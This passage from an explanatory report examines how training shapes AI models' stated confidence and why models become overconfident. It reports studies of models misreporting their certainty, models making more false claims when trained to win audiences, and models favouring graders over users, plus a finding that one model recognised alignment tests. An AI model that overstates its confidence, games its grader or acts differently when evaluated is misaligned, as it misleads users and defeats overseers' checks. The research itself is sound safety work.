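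Another way to protect accuracy is to leave the answers out of the training. In *Rewarding Doubt* (2025), Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini, Stangel and colleagues had the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model answer trivia questions first. They then treated each answer as fixed and trained only the confidence report, a whole number from 0 to 10. The reward was the logarithmic score, capped to keep penalties finite. The model couldn't increase its reward by answering badly, because the reward had no influence on its answers.

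Calibration error on the trivia questions fell from 34.6 to 2.3 points, while accuracy stayed at 63%. The probability that a randomly chosen right answer had a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one also rose, from 59% to 86%. Assigning confidence at random would give 50%.

The model's calibration error also fell on medical exam questions, from 45 points before training to 11 after. On a test of everyday reasoning, the error hardly changed, going from 28 to 29 points, though the model's confidence reports separated right answers from wrong ones somewhat better.

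Both experiments used small models, and researchers have since proposed several refinements. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) trains a model's reasoning and its confidence reports separately. *RL-ARC* (2026) scores the confidence a model expresses in its reasoning as well as in its final answer. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) replaces the written number with one read from inside the model. Training can adjust this internal number directly, but it can improve a written number only by trial and error.

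Suppose a model answers the same question 10 times and gets 7 right. Stating 70% confidence each time is calibrated but doesn't distinguish the right answers from the wrong ones. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) sets the target for each attempt to a weighted average of the question's success rate and that attempt's result, counted as 100% if right and 0% if wrong. With equal weights, the target is 85% for each right attempt and 35% for each wrong one. The average target is still 70%, so the model has no incentive to exaggerate overall.

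Models may already contain some of the information needed for honest confidence reports. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that models' internal activity contains a well-calibrated signal of whether an answer is right, but this signal is almost unrelated to the confidence they state. If we treat the signal as a model's private confidence, much of the overconfidence lies in what the model states. The researchers reduced calibration error by reading the signal and steering the stated confidence to match it.

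### How well calibrated are current models?

Leading models' calibration in 2026 depends heavily on the task. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) had models read a value from an image of a chart or table, sometimes with one further step of reasoning, and answer 41 questions about invented financial documents. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked a model to predict which open geometry problems it could solve.

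| Task | Model | Average stated confidence | Right or solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charts and tables | Anthropic's Fable 5 | 89% | 97% |
| Charts and tables | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 98% | 97% |
| Charts and tables | Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | 84% |
| Financial documents | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | about 98% | about 83% |
| Open problems in geometry | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra | 62% | 10% |

GPT-5.6 Sol looks almost perfectly calibrated on the charts, but it stated the same confidence on the harder documents. A model that always states near-certainty will appear calibrated wherever the questions are easy enough. Similarly, the version that Damani and colleagues trained with right-or-wrong rewards looked well calibrated on one dataset because nearly 90% of its answers there were right.

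In the geometry study, the model listed 100 conjectures that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and gave a probability for each. Khaitan and colleagues excluded 13, mostly because someone had already solved them or the statement was faulty. The probabilities for the other 87 implied about 54 solutions, but the model found 9 in roughly three weeks. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by stating 50% every time.

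The probabilities were still useful for choosing what to work on. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems it had given at least a 75% chance, compared with 5 of the other 70. The way it chose the problems also makes its overconfidence look worse, because a list of problems that a model rates above 50% will include many it has overrated and leave out those it has underrated. The model might look less overconfident on problems that somebody else picked.

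Models do much better on some other tests. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, which covered spatial puzzles, calculations, exact words from books and facts that nobody could look up. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best (lowest) Brier scores, at 0.103, while one human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question scored 0.105. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and reporting 25% confidence. Because the Brier score also depends on accuracy, the ranking shows which models gave the most useful combination of answers and probabilities, and the top models were not necessarily the best calibrated.

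The two best models were badly calibrated on harder material. Scale AI uses models' stated confidence to compute their calibration error on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions. In its February 2026 figures, the error was 46% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to the encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*. Mistakes in the answer key may account for some of this, since one investigation suggested that around 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong.

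Stated confidence sometimes contains no useful information. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six frontier models tried to identify the age of an answer's author. For five of them, more confident guesses were no more likely to be correct, or were less likely. Average confidence differed greatly between models, so a stated number depended more on which model gave it than on whether the guess was right. The task is narrow, but developers have noticed similar problems. Anthropic found what it called a surprising number of cases in which its Opus 5 model confidently stated an answer it was unsure of.

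### Where these rewards fall short

Calibration training carries over only partly to unfamiliar topics. Even with the Brier reward, the model in the main experiment had a calibration error of 21 points outside its training questions. When it answered the same unfamiliar question several times, it often gave high confidence to contradictory answers, so its probabilities added up to more than 100%. Reinforcement learning adjusts confidence reports to the results of past attempts, and 70% may not be right for a legal question even if the model has learned to state it for a certain kind of trivia question. Damani and colleagues suggest training for longer and on more varied questions.

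Reports can have a low calibration error and still be uninformative, like those of the forecaster who gave a 50% chance of rain every day. The Brier reward favours more informative reports. Suppose a model is 90% likely to be right on half its questions and 40% likely on the rest. Stating 65% throughout would be calibrated but earn 0.42 on average, while stating 90% and 40% where they apply would earn 0.49. To get the higher reward, the model has to be able to tell the two kinds of question apart.

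Training can lower calibration error without making stated confidence much good at separating right answers from wrong ones. Damani and colleagues took the version trained with the right-or-wrong reward and applied the Brier score only to the analysis and confidence report that followed its answer. Calibration error on HotpotQA fell to 8 points, but a right answer had higher stated confidence than a wrong one only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. For the version trained on answers and confidence together, the figure was 69%. Researchers therefore need to report both measures.

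All these rewards depend on a reliable way to check answers. If a grader wrongly rejects one in ten correct answers, a model that is right 90% of the time will learn to state 81% confidence. Graders that accept wrong answers encourage bluffing, and Kalai and colleagues warn that language models used as graders sometimes do this when an answer sounds plausible.

Long answers are harder still. A biography may contain forty true statements and two false ones, so a single probability for the whole text is of little use. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* describes a proposal to have the model state its confidence in each sentence and to score each sentence separately. This works only if someone can judge whether each sentence is true. Career advice or an assessment of a novel may have no right answer to compare with the stated confidence,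 and developers often reward the responses that people prefer instead.

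## Does seeking approval or beating rivals make AI systems overconfident?

Training on human approval seems to make language models state more confidence than they should, mainly because raters, and the programs that imitate them, give lower scores to answers that express doubt. The evidence on competition is weaker. Models trained to win over audiences made more false claims in most tests, and models' stated chances of winning rose during debates, but neither result shows that models learned to overstate their confidence by winning. The effect of competition depends largely on whether the audience can find out who was right.

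### Training on what raters like

Where no program can check an answer, developers have people compare two responses and pick the better one. People are too slow to rate every response that training produces. Developers therefore train a second program, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices. It gives each response a score R, and the usual formula for the chance that a rater prefers response A to response B is

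1/(1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B)))

If two responses have equal scores, there is a 50% chance that a person will prefer the first to the second, and if the first leads by 1 point, the chance is 73%. The developers then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce responses that score highly. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

A rater who can't tell whether an answer is right may go by how sure it sounds. Suppose a model has an answer that is only 30% likely to be right, and can state it with or without a hedge. Suppose also that raters who don't check the answer prefer the unhedged version 60% of the time, while raters who check prefer it 80% of the time if the answer is right and 10% if it is wrong, or 31% on average. If a share k of raters check, the unhedged version wins 0.6 − 0.29k of the comparisons. This is more than half unless over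 about a third of raters check, so below that share the model wins more approval by stating a probably wrong answer without a hedge.

*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) examined how raters responded to expressions of doubt and certainty in four sets of preference data. Phrases of doubt appeared in 5.02% of the responses that raters rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. Phrases of certainty, such as "I'm certain", were also slightly more common in rejected responses (2.95% against 2.72%), and raters most favored plain statements with neither kind of phrase.

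The researchers then tested a reward model trained on these data, using openings such as "I think it's" with no answer attached. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, expressions of certainty 0.82 and expressions of doubt −1.86. Under the usual formula for converting scores into preferences, the 5.9-point gap between plain and doubtful openings means that raters would prefer the plain version more than 99% of the time. The actual raters chose hedged texts only 9% less often than plain ones. The comparison is rough because they were judging whole responses, but the reward model may have exaggerated their mild dislike of doubt.

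Plain statements sound confident to users. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people the openings of answers to hard trivia questions. The participants were willing to rely on plain statements about 90% of the time, as often as on expressions of certainty. A model that drops its hedges therefore sounds certain even if its answers never express certainty.

Reward models can show a similar bias towards high numerical confidence. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) added a high confidence score (7 to 10) to one copy of each response and a low score (0 to 3) to another. The reward models they tested consistently favoured the copy with the high score, whether raters had originally chosen or rejected the response.

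Their training experiments are the best evidence that this bias carries over to the language model. Ordinary RLHF generally made two small models more accurate but worse calibrated across six sets of questions. When the researchers corrected the reward model and kept the same prompts, calibration improved. The correction trained the reward model to give higher scores to high confidence on responses raters had chosen and to low confidence on those they had rejected. On school mathematics problems, it lowered one model's calibration error by 6.4 points and raised its accuracy by 2.7.

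A second method leaves the reward model alone and adjusts the reward instead. It scores the answer without its confidence report, compares the score with a running average of recent scores, and adds

2 × (score − average) × (stated confidence − 0.5)

If the average is 1, an answer that scores 1.5 gains 0.5 for a stated confidence of 100% and loses 0.5 for a stated confidence of zero. The gain and loss are reversed for an answer that scores 0.5. This method also lowered calibration error, but it is not a proper scoring rule, because a model maximizes its reward by reporting 100% whenever its expected score is slightly above average and zero whenever it is slightly below. Both methods also use raters' preferences as a stand-in for truth.

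Newer reward models still give lower scores to answers that express doubt. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, including the top model in a public ranking and the older one that Zhou and colleagues had used. All five scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it was introduced with "I'm not entirely sure". Adding the hedge to the right answer instead reduced their accuracy at picking it over a wrong one by an average of 22.6%.

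Part of this bias was easy to remove. The researchers found the direction in each reward model's internal activity that separated hedged from direct answers, and subtracted it. The reward models then scored hedged wording higher where they had ranked the answers wrongly, and direct wording higher where they had ranked them correctly. Their average accuracy on a general test stayed at 70.1%. Removing the bias towards numerical or verbal confidence ratings was more sensitive to the strength of the correction. For one reward model, the correlation between the rating it scored highest (low, medium or high) and whether it had picked the right answer rose from 0.18 to 0.39, but a stronger correction reduced it to almost zero.

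Fein and colleagues did not train language models with these reward models, so they can't say how much of the bias would carry over. Developers may also correct for it in ways they don't publish. RLHF may not be the only source of overconfident wording. The review *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) also examines the text that models first learn from and the example conversations that teach them to follow instructions. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) finds that models also often express certainty in wrong answers in languages other than English, where listeners may interpret the same degree of hedging differently.

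### Winning over an audience

Some developers may reward a model for beating a rival's message instead of pleasing a rater. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) simulated this with two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign messages for real candidates, or social media posts about real news stories, with two competing messages about each one. An audience of 20 simulated people, all played by another language model, chose between the two, and the researchers trained the writing model on the winner. In the version below, they also trained it to predict what the audience thought of each message.

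| Task | Model | Contests won against its untrained version | Messages with false claims, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

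False claims became more common in five of the six cases, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. Real people also preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons.

The increases sound larger as percentages. El and Zou report a 14% rise in deceptive marketing for Llama, which is about three more misleading pitches per thousand. The table gives mixed evidence on whether the false claims helped win the contests. Qwen's sales pitches became less accurate but won hardly any more often, and Llama's posts became more accurate and won more often. The strongest sign that false claims helped comes from Qwen's posts, which had the largest gain in wins and nearly three times as many false claims.

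The audience saw only the two messages, so it could not compare a pitch with the product description. It also never received the product, and there were no repeat sales. Human listeners give confident speakers the most influence when they have no such feedback. The experiment did not test what would happen if buyers could return the goods.

Making false claims is also different from being miscalibrated. A model that invents a feature in a pitch expresses confidence it has no grounds for, but the researchers never asked the models how sure they were. A model could invent more features and still give accurate probabilities when asked.

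### A listener that can reject the answer

An audience can help keep a model's confidence in check if success in training depends on more than the audience's approval. In *LACIE*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) had one model answer trivia questions and another, the listener, decide whether to accept each answer. They trained the answering model based on both whether the answer was right and whether the listener accepted it.

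In a simplified version of this game, the listener accepts 90% of answers that sound confident and 30% of those that sound doubtful. If the speaker earns 1 for every accepted answer, sounding confident always pays, at 0.9 against 0.3. Now suppose it earns 1 when the listener accepts a right answer and loses 1 when the listener accepts a wrong one:

| Chance that the answer is right | Average reward for sounding confident | Average reward for sounding doubtful |
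|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.54 | 0.18 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | −0.36 | −0.12 |

The speaker now does best to sound confident only when it is more likely to be right than wrong. A larger penalty for accepted wrong answers would raise this threshold, as in the scoring rules that make not answering worthwhile.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues trained three models this way, the largest with 70 billion parameters. After training, the listener could better judge from the models' wording which answers were right. The improvement held on a second set of questions that tests truthfulness, and the models also declined to answer more often. Unlike a reward for a stated number, the method covers tone and phrasing as well as explicit statements of confidence.

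The trivia game works only because the trainers know the answers. The speaker also learns to suit one simulated listener, and people with other habits may interpret the same wording differently. The trivia game and the sales experiment both reward a speaker through an audience's reactions, but only the trivia game penalizes the speaker for misleading its listener.

### Models that debate each other

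Models can also become more confident during a contest without any training on its result. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025), models argued opposite sides and stated their chance of winning at the start and as the debate went on. Only one side can win, so accurate estimates would average 50% at every stage.

| Debate | Average stated chance at the opening | At the closing |
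|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9% | 83.3% |
| Same model on both sides | 64.1% | 75.2% |
| Same model, told its chance was 50% | 50.0% | 57.1% |
| Same model, with public bets | 63.5% | 74.2% |

Some debaters may have had good reason to become more confident, but their opponents should then have become less confident, and instead average confidence rose. Experienced human debaters also favour the side they were randomly assigned. Preparing one side of a case may have a similar effect on a model, because the text it has just written is mostly arguments for that side.

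Making the models' bets public hardly changed them, so there is little sign that the models inflated their confidence to intimidate an opponent or impress a judge. They were already overconfident at the opening of the debates. This could come from RLHF, human writing or the instruction to argue a case, but the debates can't separate these possible causes.

These figures come from early 2025 models and concern a model's chance of winning, not its chance of being right. Each model reported its own confidence, so the figures may not match any estimate inside it.

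### How an unrewarded habit can spread

A habit can become more common in training even if nobody rewards it. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that an equation from evolutionary biology, which George Price published in 1970, also describes reinforcement learning. For a trait that anyone can see in the text, such as a hedge, it is

change in the average trait = covariance(w, s)

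Here s is how much of the trait a response has, and w is the factor by which training multiplies that response's probability. Suppose half of a model's responses are plainly worded, with s = 1, and half are hedged, with s = 0. An update makes the plain responses 10% more likely and the hedged ones 10% less likely. The covariance of w and s is 0.5 × 1.1 − 0.5 = 0.05, so the share of plain responses rises from 50% to 55%. The equation holds whether training rewarded plain wording itself or something that tends to go with it.

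The researchers demonstrated this with a very small model that answered arithmetic questions with four options. Each question came with a suggested answer from another person, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was right. When the suggestions were right at least half the time during training, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in later tests. It didn't do this when they were right only 10% or 25% of the time, which is no better than guessing at random.

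Confident wording could spread in the same way under a reward that counts only right answers. The training method here compares several answers to the same question, so confidently worded answers would have to be right more often than hedged answers to that question. Sounding surer on easy questions would not be enough. Soubki and colleagues did not measure confidence, and their equation accounts for past changes without forecasting later ones.

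An overconfident model may have picked up a habit of speech, or it may be adapting to what it expects a grader to reward. A habit should appear everywhere, while a model that seeks reward might sound certain for one grader and modest for another. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by training models on invented documents in which the grader wants one thing and users or developers want another. If a model learned only that its grader likes a certain style of code, it might adopt that style because it assumes users like it too. When the method was applied to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run, later versions sided more with the grader.

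Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, offers a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward. A toy model in *Physics of RL* leads to the same hypothesis.

Neither Højmark's study nor van der Weij's is about calibration, but they make it plausible that a model could learn to express the confidence its graders like. Researchers could test this directly with the method of conflicting beliefs, by teaching a model that its grader rewards certainty while its users want accurate probabilities, and seeing which it gives. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* provides more direct evidence of overclaiming. It reports that models in controlled tests learned to overstate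 the correctness of their answers, sometimes while their ordinary performance scores held steady or improved.

### How close is the comparison with evolution?

The parts of the contest and signalling models have rough counterparts in training:

| In the human and animal models | In training for approval or victory |
|---|---|
| Prize V | A higher score, or the audience's vote |
| Fight cost c | What the model loses when a confident claim proves wrong |
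| Listeners' scepticism | How far raters or the reward model mark down unsupported confidence |
| Copying the successful | An update that makes high-scoring responses more likely |

Competition between AI systems often has no equivalent of c, the cost of fighting in Johnson and Fowler's model. A fight in that model settles who is stronger, but nothing in El and Zou's sales contests settled whose pitch was true, so a writer lost nothing by making a false claim unless it sounded implausible. When c is zero, Johnson and Fowler's model predicts that everyone ends up claiming the resource. Yet false claims stayed below 8% of messages in every case in the sales contests. Training was short and the models started out mostly truthful, so the rate might have risen with longer competition.

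Listeners in the signalling models adjust how much they discount the claims they hear, but a reward model normally stays fixed while the language model adapts to it. It therefore keeps rewarding exaggeration as much as before until the developers retrain it on new ratings.

Users do adjust to an overconfident AI, though slowly. Zhou and colleagues had people play 50 rounds of trivia with an imaginary AI, deciding each time whether to rely on its answer. For one group, the AI expressed certainty about five wrong answers in the first 20 rounds. It was well calibrated in the remaining 30, but these players made the right choice in only 86% of them, compared with 98% for players whose AI had at first been underconfident. The first group had also begun to rely more on hedged answers, all of which were wrong. This loss of trust affects the model only if developers use it in training.

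Selection can continue after training. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) points out that customers give the next job to the AI agent that completed the last one, and that platforms cut off agents that break rules. This is closer to reputation than RLHF is. This kind of selection should favour agents whose confidence is accurate if customers can tell whether the job was done well, and agents that sound convincing if they can't.

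### Stated confidence and internal estimates

Trivers argued that self-deception helps people deceive others by hiding signs of doubt that their face or voice might reveal. Raters see only a model's text, so the model can earn approval by changing its words alone. This is a reason to expect approval training to distort models' stated confidence more than their internal estimates. Some models have a well-calibrated internal signal that is almost unrelated to their stated confidence, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't show that RLHF caused the mismatch.

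Leng and colleagues note that the probabilities with which a model produces its answers also become more extreme after RLHF. This can happen without a change in the model's estimates. Suppose its evidence favours one answer by 70% to 30%. It should produce that answer 70% of the time if it is predicting text, but every time if it is rewarded for each right answer. Its output then looks completely certain, though the model may still estimate a 70% chance that the answer is right.

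Developers could create the pressure that Trivers described if they rewarded a model based on readings of its internal confidence, because the model could then get more reward by changing the signal being read. They can avoid creating that incentive by using the readings only to audit the model. They would still need to check the readings regularly. Soubki and colleagues warn that training can change how a model represents a trait, so that an old measure no longer tracks it.

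### What designers can do that selection can't

Developers choose the payoffs and can change them when they see a bad result. If hedging lowers a model's score, they can correct the reward model or penalize confident mistakes. Soubki and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty for any unwanted trait. For overconfidence, the penalty should depend on the gap between confidence and accuracy, because penalizing confident wording in general would make a model hedge even when it has good reason to be sure.

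Developers can also check far more claims than any listener could. A client who hears one claim a week may need years to catch a small exaggeration, but a developer can ask a model 10,000 questions in one test. If the model's stated confidence is 90% for every answer and it is calibrated, between about 89.4% and 90.6% of its answers should be right, so even an exaggeration of one percentage point would probably show. The developer can repeat the test on copies of the model saved after each stage of training to find out when the exaggeration began.

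Even large audits can't check a model's confidence on questions without known answers, where developers most need human approval as a reward. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Apollo Research found in 2025 that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 often identified alignment evaluations as tests. Audits therefore need to include ordinary requests whose outcomes become known later, such as forecasts or software repairs, and compare the model's stated confidence on those requests with its stated confidence in tests.
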